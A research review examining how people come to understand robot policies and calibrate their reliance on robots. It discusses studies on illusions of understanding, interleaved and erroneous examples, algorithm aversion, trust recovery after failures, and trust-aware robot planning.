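A person's felt understanding can also fall when they try to use what they know, even without a new example. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), people rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each worked, read an expert's explanation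 and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four suspected causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have observed, and they mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also have little idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and little practice in giving one. For example, someone may say that the delivery robot "avoids mud to save points" without realising that they do not know how long a detour it would take to avoid the mud.

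The wording of a question can also affect how people rate their understanding. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. People rating their own understanding may likewise judge whether they can use something rather than whether they know its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) reports that ratings fall when the question emphasises the mechanism. The same person could therefore rate "I understand how the robot works" and "I know how to use the robot" differently.

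*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may also count information as their own knowledge because they can easily get it from a search engine or an AI system. If a robot's explanations are still on the screen when people rate their understanding, their ratings may partly reflect what they can look up.

Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion using explanations of AI decisions. Participants acted as lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. Colours showed how much each detail, such as the borrower's number of dependents, had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and another 107 worked alone online.

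Participants explored the explanations, then wrote 50 to 100 words about how the AI made its predictions. Next they answered eight questions, such as what risk the AI would assign to a new borrower. Finally they saw their answers beside the correct ones. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
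| After seeing AI estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People who had a moderator rated their own understanding of the AI significantly lower after writing an explanation. They had received no new information about the AI, so trying to explain it seems to have exposed gaps in their knowledge. People who worked alone spent less time writing (6.7 minutes on average, compared with 10.9), and their ratings did not fall significantly.

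Answering the test questions did not lower ratings in either group, although people averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight, and guessing would have scored 1.86. The large fall among people working alone came only when they saw their results. Ratings fell more for people who had got fewer answers right, so the ratings then matched what each person knew more closely. But the results also included explanations for each test case, so this fall did not come from testing alone.

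*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reported that people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fall after they apply it. Chromik and colleagues' findings suggest that this depends on whether people notice a problem as they apply it. Suppose someone confidently says that they understand the delivery robot, and a researcher then asks which way it will go around a new patch of mud. If they realise they cannot tell, their rating may fall even though they have seen nothing new. If they quickly choose a wrong route and never see the answer, their rating may stay the same.

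Researchers who compare different kinds of robot example should therefore show either every group or none its test results before asking for ratings.

### When difficulty does not help

Interleaving is not always better than blocking. *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 238 results from 59 studies of the two methods. On average, the difference was 0.42 standard deviations (Hedges' g) in favour of interleaving, but it depended on the learning material.

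| Material | Average effect of interleaving |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs of natural objects | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Explanatory texts | Not significant |
| Words | −0.39 |

Results varied considerably even for the same type of material. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the spread that Brunmair and Richter estimate between samples, interleaving would harm learning in about one case in six. The overall average may also be too high because studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. One correction for this bias lowers the average to 0.29, although separate checks found signs of the bias only for artificial pictures.

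Few of the studies used words, so the negative average may reflect their particular tasks. Kornell and Bjork deliberately created a similar reversal. They gave 20 students sets of six phrases that a single word could complete, such as "___ cracker", "___ truck" and "___ ant" for "fire", and asked them to find and remember each word. Students remembered 34% of the words when the six phrases for a word came together and 22% when phrases for different words were mixed, because mixing made the puzzles almost impossible to solve.

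One theory, the *attentional bias framework*, explains both results. Interleaving helps when people confuse similar categories, because it draws attention to differences between neighbouring examples. Blocking draws attention to what examples share, which helps when the common feature is hard to find. Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving did help more when the categories were similar.

Brunmair and Richter also found that interleaving helped more when examples *within* a category were less alike, although a common feature should be hard to find in such examples. They consider this consistent with the theory, but by their description of it, blocking should work better when all the examples look very different. The evidence that similar categories favour interleaving is therefore clearer than the evidence that varied examples of one category favour blocking.

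The timing of examples supports the idea that comparison matters. In studies that varied the gaps between examples, interleaving had an average effect of 0.73 when examples followed one another directly, but a nonsignificant 0.22 when pauses separated them. The effect of interleaving did not detectably depend on the delay before the test or on whether the test used old or new examples.

A difficulty can also demand more than a learner can manage. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues that the benefits of difficulty depend on working memory, which can hold only a limited amount at once. Material is more demanding when it has many parts that affect one another and when the learner knows little about it. In Lee and colleagues' 2022 study, people found the belief-based demonstrations more effortful, but these demonstrations led to worse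 answers on easy tests only when they introduced every feature at once. The load on working memory may explain this result.

*Contemporary pedagogy* notes that difficulties stop being desirable if learners lack the knowledge or skills to respond to them. But students with lower grades do not always benefit less. In Boedeker and colleagues' experiment, interactive sessions benefited medical students with below-median grades by 0.43 standard deviations more than those with above-median grades.

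Some difficulties take effort but teach nothing useful. *Congruency Encoding Effects on Recognition Memory* reports that conflicting information improved later memory in some experiments but not in others, depending on which stage of mental processing it affected. Viewers of a blurred clip of the delivery robot would put their effort into making out the picture instead of working out how the robot chooses its route.

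Practice can strengthen mistakes if nobody corrects them. In Kornell and Bjork's recognition experiment, students received no feedback, and their accuracy fell during the test. Kornell and Bjork suggest that when students wrongly attributed a painting to an artist they had studied, the mistake distorted their idea of that artist's style. Someone who repeatedly predicts a robot's route without seeing where it goes might also become more attached to a wrong rule.

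### What should happen with robots?

These findings apply most directly to how a designer orders robot clips. Suppose the delivery robot crosses damp grass but avoids wet grass, which looks almost the same. One group of viewers sees six clips of damp grass and then six of wet grass, while a second group sees the same 12 clips in a mixed order. The mixed order should feel less clear, so the second group should rate their understanding lower while they study. But they should predict the robot's route in new yards more accurately, even if they are tested immediately.

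Mixing should help much less if the robot crosses grass but avoids deep snow, because viewers are unlikely to confuse the two. It might even do harm if the robot slows down near fragile objects and the clips show a vase, a carton of eggs and a tray of seedlings, because viewers may need to see these together to notice what they have in common. The evidence on varied examples makes this prediction less certain.

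A designer could add retrieval practice by asking viewers to recall what the robot did in earlier clips instead of showing the clips again. Viewers who rewatch the clips should feel more confident and may do better a few minutes later, but they should remember less after a week. Lee and colleagues tested people right after the lessons, so they could not have detected a benefit that takes days to appear. Asking viewers to predict a route and then showing them the robot's choice would also correct their mistakes, but their ratings might fall once they saw how many they had made.

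Critical states, failure cases and near misses test the theory less directly because they also change what people learn about the robot. If viewers predict the robot's behavior better after seeing it stuck on wet grass, the extra information may have helped them, regardless of how hard the clip was to understand. A researcher could separate the effect of information from the effect of difficulty by showing everyone the same failures and near misses and varying only their order, or whether viewers must recall them.

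Lower ratings alone would not support the theory, because badly chosen clips can also lower them. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a study in which the mixed clips felt harder but did not help people tell damp grass from wet grass, either immediately or a week later.

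## Does correcting a wrong demonstration teach a robot's policy better?

Another way to make a lesson harder is to use erroneous examples, in which learners find, explain and correct a deliberate mistake. These have helped pupils in some classrooms but not others, and the first attempt to use them with simulated robots was too small to show whether they work.

### Correcting another pupil's decimals

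Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, gave 208 middle-school pupils an online lesson on decimals. One group corrected mistakes in 24 problems and solved another 12 themselves. In one problem, which Sumeracki describes in *Learning Math from Errors*, an invented pupil had continued the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 with .12 and .16, treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. The group typed in the correct answers, 1.2 and 1.6, and picked explanations of the mistake and of the right answer from lists. The other group solved all 36 problems themselves and picked explanations of the right answers. The program told both groups whether they were correct.

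Each mistake came from a common misconception, such as the belief that a decimal with more digits is larger, which would make 0.625 larger than 0.82. A pupil with that misconception therefore sees an answer they might have given themselves.

The two groups did about equally well on a test straight after the lesson, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher. They were also better at judging which of their own answers were right (0.49 standard deviations), but they liked the lesson less. *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) repeated the experiment with 390 pupils. Again there was no immediate difference, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. Pupils who had only solved problems liked their lesson more and found the program easier to use. The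 researchers had already argued in *Erroneous examples as desirable difficulty* that such delayed benefits are typical of desirable difficulties.

In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) combined the data from both experiments. Pupils who had corrected errors had a clear advantage a week later on only one of four misconceptions, the belief that decimals between 0 and 1 are less than zero. They gained 15 percentage points on those questions, while the other pupils gained 8. Both groups gained 11 points on questions about treating the two sides of the decimal point as separate numbers, the kind of mistake in the sequence above.

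The researchers also trained a program to detect confusion and frustration from pupils' behaviour, such as a series of widely scattered wrong answers. By its estimate, pupils were confused or frustrated on 34% of the problems in the lesson with errors and 25% in the other lesson. But the more confused pupils did worse on later tests, even after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge. Richey and colleagues conclude that pupils learned more *despite* their confusion. However, the detector relied partly on the number of wrong answers, so it would tend to pick out pupils who were struggling with decimals anyway.

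### The benefit disappears

Pupils who corrected errors also answered more questions about why an answer was right or wrong, and spent nearly twice as long on the lesson. Either could explain their better scores. Richey, McLaren and colleagues (2019), in *Confrustion in Learning from Erroneous Examples*, repeated the comparison with 174 pupils and removed one of the extra questions to make it fairer. They also made the wording of the explanations more precise, so that "longer decimals are larger" became a statement about digits to the right of the decimal point.

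| Pupils and lesson | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| 598 pupils, earlier experiments: corrected errors | 67% | 73% |
| 598 pupils, earlier experiments: solved problems | 64% | 68% |
| 174 pupils, revised lesson: corrected errors | 59% | 62% |
| 174 pupils, revised lesson: solved problems | 62% | 63% |

In the revised lesson, pupils who solved problems did slightly better on the immediate test than those who corrected errors, after an adjustment for earlier knowledge (p = 0.045), but the groups did not differ significantly a week later (p = 0.26). The researchers mainly suspect the new wording, because pupils took about ten minutes longer than in the earlier experiments. But they had changed several things at once, so they could not rule out the missing question as a cause. Pupils who corrected errors still spent 11 minutes longer than the others, with no measurable benefit.

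Other results are also modest. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* (Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, 2020) found that undergraduates practising fractions learned no more when their practice also included erroneous examples. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers and found that erroneous examples had an average advantage of 0.136 standard deviations over correct examples or problem solving, enough to move an average learner to about the 55th percentile. The advantage was larger when learners had to explain the error or the lesson explained it.

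Explaining does not help in every kind of lesson. Learning and the Brain, a website for teachers, summarises a meta-analysis of worked examples in mathematics, in which prompts to explain the examples reduced learning on average and correct examples were particularly effective. Explaining could help in some lessons and not others if it is most useful when there is an error to account for. *Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) offers some support for this. In its algebra experiment, all three kinds of worked example reduced misconceptions more than problem solving did, so pupils did not need to see errors to get this benefit. But pupils who studied incorrect examples explained the procedures better, which accounted for their advantage over the other example groups in solving problems.

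### Wrong routes for two robots

Rithika Narayan's 2025 thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, applied the method to robots. Participants learned the delivery and skateboard tasks used in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

Narayan used Lee and colleagues' partial version of the lesson, which included practice tests and corrections but no extra help. All participants saw the same demonstrations and practice environments, and only the form of the practice tests differed.

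| Group | People | What they did in each practice test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14 | Predicted the robot's route |
| Explanation | 13 | Predicted the route and wrote down their reasons |
| Wrong demonstration | 12 | Saw a wrong route, wrote why it was wrong, then gave the right route and their reasons |

Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes people had made in Lee and colleagues' study. If more than half of the wrong answers to a test were the same route, Narayan used that route. Otherwise, Narayan looked for wrong routes that carried the same total penalty for the robot and could have come from the same misunderstanding. For example, some people's routes suggested that they thought a muddy square carried a smaller penalty than two steps. To correct this belief, the erroneous example could show the delivery robot driving straight through the mud in its first yard, and the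 learner would have to work out that it should have taken two extra steps to go round.

After the lessons, all participants predicted routes in new environments, without writing explanations or seeing wrong routes. They took a similar test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted how many routes were optimal and calculated regret, the reward lost compared with the best route. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether each demonstration or test had improved their understanding and how taxing the lesson was.

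Narayan expected the wrong-demonstration group to do best on both tests and to retain the most. Narayan also expected this group to give the highest ratings for improved understanding and for effort, and the prediction-only group to give the lowest.

### Did people remember more?

None of Narayan's six hypotheses held up. The three groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

| Measure | Difference between groups |
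|---|---|
| Optimal routes, first test | p = 0.53 |
| Optimal routes, later test | p = 0.87 |
| Regret, first test | p = 0.70 |
| Regret, later test | p = 0.93 |
| Change in optimal routes | p = 0.59 |
| Change in regret | p = 0.23 |
| Rated improvement in understanding | p = 0.25 |
| Rated effort | p = 0.35 |

The thesis's abstract nevertheless suggests that wrong demonstrations and explanations improve retention, referring to a trend among the 30 people who returned for the later test. On average, the explanation and wrong-demonstration groups gave more optimal routes than they had the day before, while the prediction-only group gave fewer.

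The trend is about as large as chance would produce. Narayan's test statistics imply that differences between the groups account for about 4% of the variation in how people's optimal routes changed and about 10% of the variation in regret. If the form of the practice tests made no difference, differences between three groups of this size would still account for about 7% on average.

"Retention" is also an odd word for the trend, since it normally means forgetting less, and scores in two of the groups rose without any further teaching. People may have learned from taking the first test or thought about the tasks overnight, but chance is enough to explain the rise. The groups scored almost the same on the later test.

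But the experiment was far too small to show that the method fails. Only 10 people in the wrong-demonstration group and 12 in the prediction-only group took the later test. With groups that small, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 1.25 standard deviations, twice the largest advantage in the decimal experiments. Narayan recommends at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. Even 40 may be too few, since detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, the size in the combined decimal data, would require about 215 per group.

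The difficulty of the tasks may also have hidden a difference. Narayan suspects that many people found the delivery task so easy that they had little room to improve, and the skateboard task so hard that they had little room to get worse. The later test also came after only about a day, whereas the pupils who studied decimals were tested again after a week.

The ratings provide little evidence about felt understanding, but Narayan noticed in the pilot study that people tended to rate a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is common, a demonstration that corrects a misconception will get a lower rating than one that teaches the viewer nothing new. The experiment did not measure people's confidence in each prediction, so it cannot show whether correcting errors made them better judges of their own answers, as it did with decimals.

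### The mistake or the explanation?

Narayan's design can partly separate the effect of explaining from the effect of correcting a wrong route. Comparing the explanation group with the prediction-only group shows what people gain from writing down their reasons. The wrong-demonstration group was also given a wrong route, but it wrote a second explanation too, so any advantage over the explanation group could come from the extra writing. A fourth group that corrected wrong routes without explaining anything would have helped to settle this.

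The people who only explained their predictions had the largest fall in regret, which does not support attributing the trend to the wrong demonstrations. However, this difference was not significant either, and five of the 13 people in that group did not return.

Some of the written explanations were brief or nonsensical, so people may not have done the thinking that the method depends on. Training them to analyse errors might help. *Learning from errors?* (2022) followed medical students in China who worked through erroneous examples in a statistics course. Scores for the 47 students trained to analyse errors dropped by 0.5 points between the mid-term and final exams, from 78.0 to 77.5. Scores for the 44 without training dropped by 1.7 points, from 74.3 to 72.5. Both declines were small, and the trained students were already ahead at the mid-term.

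### How people explained the robots

Narayan also used the explanations to study how people reason about robots. Two people sorted 363 explanations into five types, and agreed on 78% of the 72 that both read. Narayan then classified each of the 25 people who wrote explanations by the type they used most.

| Main type of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Weighed costs and rewards, such as whether a recharge is worth the distance | 15 |
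| Restated the task or its instructions | 4 |
| Said how confident or confused they were | 3 |
| Copied earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The 15 people who weighed costs and rewards generally predicted routes better than the rest. Narayan takes this as support for modelling viewers as people who infer a reward function, as Lee and colleagues do when choosing demonstrations. The groups are tiny, though, and people who already understood a robot would find it easier to describe its trade-offs. Being asked for reasons may also have prompted people to think about costs. Most people in Lage and colleagues' HIV task looked for similar cases instead, so people's approach probably depends on the task.

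### Remembering the wrong route

Richey and colleagues note that studies in mathematics do not support the worry that people will remember a mistake and forget that it was one, particularly when the lesson clearly marks the error. But a pupil who half remembers seeing .12 after 0.8 can check by adding 0.4 to 0.8, which gives 1.2. A viewer who half remembers the delivery robot driving through mud cannot check the route this way, because it would be right for a robot with a smaller penalty for mud.

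In Horter and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a robot arm's incorrect motions, labelled as wrong, recognised the correct motion at least as well as people who had not seen them. This is mildly reassuring, but the test came soon after the lesson, when people were likely to remember the labels. A direct check would be to test people a week later and count how many of their mistakes repeat the incorrect motions they saw.

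Showing the right and wrong routes together may not prevent confusion. The dissertation *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* reports that pupils who compared incorrect and correct examples directly learned no more than those who studied them one after another, and in one case some learned less. Beginners may be most at risk. Richey and colleagues cite an experiment by Große and Renkl in which mixing correct and incorrect examples helped students who already knew a lot about the subject but harmed those who knew little. The decimal lesson helped both groups, perhaps because it gave more guidance. Narayan suggests reserving wrong demonstrations for people familiar with robots.

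Research on people's own mistakes is more encouraging. People correct an error more readily if they were confident when they made it, which psychologists call the *hypercorrection effect*. One explanation is that people pay more attention to a correction that surprises them. Duke Today (2012) describes an experiment in which students answered 120 science questions, such as what a camel stores in its hump. They rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one. Students who retook the test six minutes later corrected 86% of their errors, and were more likely to correct those they had been confident about.

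*The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* reports that after a week, students still corrected confident errors more often than hesitant ones, but corrected fewer errors overall. When they failed to correct an error, they sometimes repeated their original wrong answer. A viewer who was sure that the robot would drive through the mud may therefore learn quickly that it goes round, but later forget this and expect it to drive through again.

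Narayan's wrong demonstrations may not have produced much of this surprise. The program told people the route was wrong before they made a prediction, so someone who would have confidently chosen it might never have realized they would have been wrong. The prediction-only group chose a route and then found out whether it was wrong, which is closer to the science-question experiment. Kapur, whom Richey and colleagues also cite, found that students understood a new concept better after failing at a problem themselves than after examining someone else's failed solution.

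A designer could combine the methods by asking viewers to predict the robot's route and rate their confidence before revealing what it does. Viewers who are wrong would then explain their own mistake instead of an invented one. The designer should also retest the most confident mistakes a week later, because those are the most likely to come back.

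## Does seeing failures lead people to rely on a robot more appropriately?

For someone supervising a robot, *appropriate reliance* means leaving it the jobs it will do well and taking over the rest. Seeing failures often lowers people's trust in a robot, but this helps only if they then take over the jobs it would do badly.

### Less trust is not better trust

Suppose there are ten easy jobs and ten hard ones. A robot would succeed on 9 of the easy jobs and 3 of the hard ones, while its supervisor would succeed on 6 of each.

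| Who does the work | Easy jobs completed | Hard jobs completed | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does everything | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| The supervisor does everything | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The supervisor takes over only the hard jobs | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| The supervisor takes over only the easy jobs | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A supervisor who never trusts the robot completes 12 jobs, the same number as one who always trusts it, but works much harder. A supervisor who takes over half the jobs at random also completes 12 on average. One who takes over only the hard jobs completes 15.

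Real supervisors will not always recognise a hard job. If they classify a share *a* of the jobs correctly,

jobs completed = 9 + 6a

Guessing which jobs are hard results in 12 completed jobs on average, and classifying 80% of jobs correctly results in 13.8. A clip of a failure is therefore useful if it helps the supervisor recognise hard jobs. If the clip only makes the supervisor doubt the robot, it has no benefit in this example and does harm when most jobs are easy. With 16 easy jobs and 4 hard ones, the robot alone would complete 15.6 on average and the supervisor alone 12, so a supervisor who never used the robot would complete 3.6 fewer jobs than the robot alone.

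Understanding a robot better does not guarantee better decisions about relying on it. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, people learned which policy was better but may not have taken over at the right moments. Huber and colleagues' participants understood the Pacman agents better but were no better at choosing between them.

### People abandon a forecaster that beats them

Seeing errors can make people reject a system that they would do better to use. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five forecasting studies. In the first, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend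 on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

The model forecast more accurately than people did. Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's were off by 23 percentile points on average and their own by 27. In two later studies, about air traffic in US states, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In the four studies with a comparison group, even people who had seen the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three.

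People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors. Some loss of confidence in the model may have been deserved, since a forecast that misses by 23 points is poor, but people ended up about equally confident in both forecasters even though the model was clearly better. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

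This is a serious objection to showing people failures, but the forecasting task differs from supervising a robot in two ways. People had to use either the model or their own judgement for all the students. The model's errors also had no visible pattern, so seeing it misjudge a student taught people little except that it could be wrong. Someone who sees a delivery robot get stuck on wet grass, by contrast, can look out for wet grass.

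Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later argued in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They pointed out that one influential group of contrary findings came from people who had just seen an algorithm err, while others concerned matters of taste, such as which jokes or films someone will like. The first study by Dietvorst and colleagues fits this view, because people who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves.

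Giving people some control may also reduce the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A supervisor who can take over individual jobs has more control than that, so seeing failures may discourage them less than it discouraged the forecasters.

### Errors at the beginning or at the end

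People who see a system's errors early may rely on it differently from people who see the same errors late. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested this with a program that searches cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot. Participants used it to check whether kitchen staff were following eight rules. Four rules involved things the program recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half of the 110 people in the analysis started with the four rules that exposed the program's weaknesses, and the rest started with the other four.

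| | Weaknesses first, compared with strengths first |
|---|---|
| Mistakes about whether staff followed the rules | Fewer |
| Estimates of the program's accuracy where it was weak | No significant difference |
| Estimates of its accuracy where it was strong | Too low |
| Confidence in those estimates of its strengths | Lower |
| Predictions of the program's answers | No significant difference |

People who saw the program's weaknesses first made better decisions without understanding the program better. Predictions of its answers to new searches were about 60% correct on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The early errors seem to have made people more wary in general, which worked because they could check the videos themselves. They were like the supervisor in the earlier example who would succeed on nearly every job. Distrusting the system everywhere is a good strategy for such a supervisor,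 but a poor one for a supervisor who succeeds on 6 jobs in 10.

The researchers attribute the better decisions to people relying more on themselves, but the evidence for this is indirect. People who saw the program's weaknesses first reported using its explanations less, yet they spent no more time on the task and ran no more searches. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the other group reached the most misleading rules at the end.

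A larger project found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed people blurred photographs with a box meant to mark a face. People had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but some people met most of the errors in the first half and others in the second. The groups placed the boxes about equally well (75% to 76% overlap with the true position). On hard photographs with a misplaced box, people who had met most errors early agreed with the box slightly less than those who met them late (average overlap of 19% compared with 24%, p < 0.001). The groups' ratings of the system's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, so people seem not to have noticed that their behaviour had changed.

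In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions, believing that the system had been updated in between. The number of errors in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the system in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. If so, people who had learned to watch for a robot's fault could stop watching for it after an update, even if the fault remained.

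The two projects may have found different results because their tasks required different amounts of checking. Participants in the face experiments had to judge every box, while users of the cooking program could accept its search results without watching the videos. Supervising a robot is often more like using the cooking program, so early impressions could matter more with robots than the face experiments suggest.

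### Two successes after a slip

Trust in physical robots can recover quickly after a failure. When Violette and colleagues had people bet on a robot arm or a coin toss, bets on the robot fell most after it failed to grip the bottle or froze. They fell less, by 1.68 points on a scale from −5 to 5, after it put a marker in a mug instead of putting the bottle in the trash. After everyone watched two more videos, in which the robot succeeded, 95% of the 326 participants chose the robot over the coin toss with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, although this last choice involved no money.

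Recovery was not quite complete. People whose first video had ended in failure averaged 3.88 at this point, compared with 4.58 for people whose first video had ended in success (p < 0.001). A small difference is reasonable. If someone starts with no idea of the robot's success rate and treats every rate as equally likely, then after s successes in n attempts they should expect it to succeed next time with probability

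(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 33% after a single failure, 60% after a failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. So it would be sensible to prefer the coin after the failure and the robot after the two successes. It is unclear whether people were too sure, because the scores do not translate into probabilities.

Seeing the robot fail and then succeed in the same video raised people's bets by about as much as seeing it succeed immediately. The type of failure made no significant difference (p = 0.54). Bets rose by 1.93 points even when the robot threw away a reusable thermos before the bottle. That increase is reasonable for a bet that covers only the bottle, but the owner of the thermos would want to supervise this robot more closely.

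### Robots that know they have failed

A robot can also respond to its own failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to fit flat shapes into an outline. The robot made one error in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held the piece. For 18 people it made the same error three times, and for the other 36 it made each error once.

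The robot's reaction varied too. Once it gave no sign of having noticed the error. Once it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix any problems. Once it named the error, apologised and corrected the mistake itself if a piece was missing or misplaced.

Average trust dropped from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no errors, to 5.69 after the first failure. Whether the robot repeated one error or made different ones had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.36). People rated the robot as less intelligent when its second error was of a new kind (p < 0.05), but this difference disappeared by the third error, so there is little evidence that the variety of errors matters.

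The robot's reaction to its failure mattered more. After a failed grip or a misplaced piece, people trusted the robot more if it showed partial or full awareness of the failure than if it showed none (p < 0.001). Full awareness had no significant advantage over partial awareness, although only the fully aware robot repaired its mistakes. After the robot froze, showing awareness made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a pause leaves nothing to repair, and that people may not have thought of it as a failure until the robot apologised. When the robot stayed silent, some participants did not know whether to help, and one thought they had misread the puzzle.

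A robot's awareness of its own failures could improve reliance as well as trust. In the example with ten easy and ten hard jobs, the robot fails on 8 of the 20. If it detected 6 of these failures and handed those jobs over, the supervisor would complete 3.6 of them on average, bringing the total to 15.6, slightly more than the supervisor could achieve by sorting the jobs perfectly in advance. But this works only if someone can still do the job after the robot has failed, which is impossible if, for example, the robot has broken the glass it was handling. The experimenters also scripted the robot's awareness, so it was never mistaken. A real robot will miss some of its failures, and a supervisor who is used to its apologies may assume it has succeeded when it doesn't apologize.

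Like the betting experiment, the puzzle study shows how failures change trust, but not whether the change was justified. It collected only comments and ratings of trust and intelligence, and did not test whether people could tell when the robot would fail.

### Searching for the trigger

To take over at the right time, a supervisor needs to know what triggers a failure. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) asked 13 graduate students to identify the trigger for a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. The students watched two clips of the fault, suggested what might trigger it, and tested their ideas on more clips.

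Eight participants used ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recorded clips. They chose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should change along the way. The other five could only browse 40 clips that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV method had picked as important and varied.

| | First hypotheses included the exact trigger | Final answer was the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for clips (8 people) | 2 | 4 |
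| Saw fixed highlights (5 people) | 4 | 1 |

People with fixed highlights more often had the right idea at first, but three of the four who did later replaced it with a vaguer one. The numbers are far too small to establish either difference (exact test, p ≈ 0.10 for the first hypotheses and p ≈ 0.57 for the final answers). The highlights group also suggested more hypotheses each (1.8 on average, compared with 1.25), which improved their chances of including the right one. The menus may have helped the other group by listing lanes and positions relative to other cars, the terms needed to describe the trigger.

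Four of the eight people who searched became less confident, because the clips contradicted their hypothesis or because they realised that they had not found the exact answer. Three of the five with fixed highlights also became less confident, but because they never saw the clips they needed to test their ideas. One said that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". Confidence ratings alone would not distinguish these reasons. One person who searched grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

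The people who searched were also more satisfied on average, even though half of them had lost confidence. People may accept evidence against their own ideas more easily when they have looked for it themselves. Searching could also make their distrust more selective, because people who have searched for clips with and without the trigger have seen where the car drives well. But participants in this experiment were not asked when they would take over.

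### A robot that drops bottles on purpose

A robot can also try to adjust people's trust in it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot arm to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reached for each object, the person could let it continue or take over. Each outcome earned the team points, so we can calculate how reliable the robot must be before it is better to let it continue than to take over.

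| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over | Leave it alone if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% of the time |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% of the time |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% of the time |

Appropriate reliance therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the robot's ability. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time with every object, a person should let it move the can but not the glass.

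The program represents trust as a number from 1 to 7 that rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails. It cannot observe this number, so it estimates it from the robot's record and from whether the person takes over. It then plans the order in which to move the objects so that the team should earn the most points. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory, the robot never failed. It moved the bottles first and left the glass until people trusted it more. A robot whose program did not account for trust started with the glass, and many people stopped it. With the trust-aware robot, people took over moving the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory. This greater reliance was appropriate because the robot could handle the glass.

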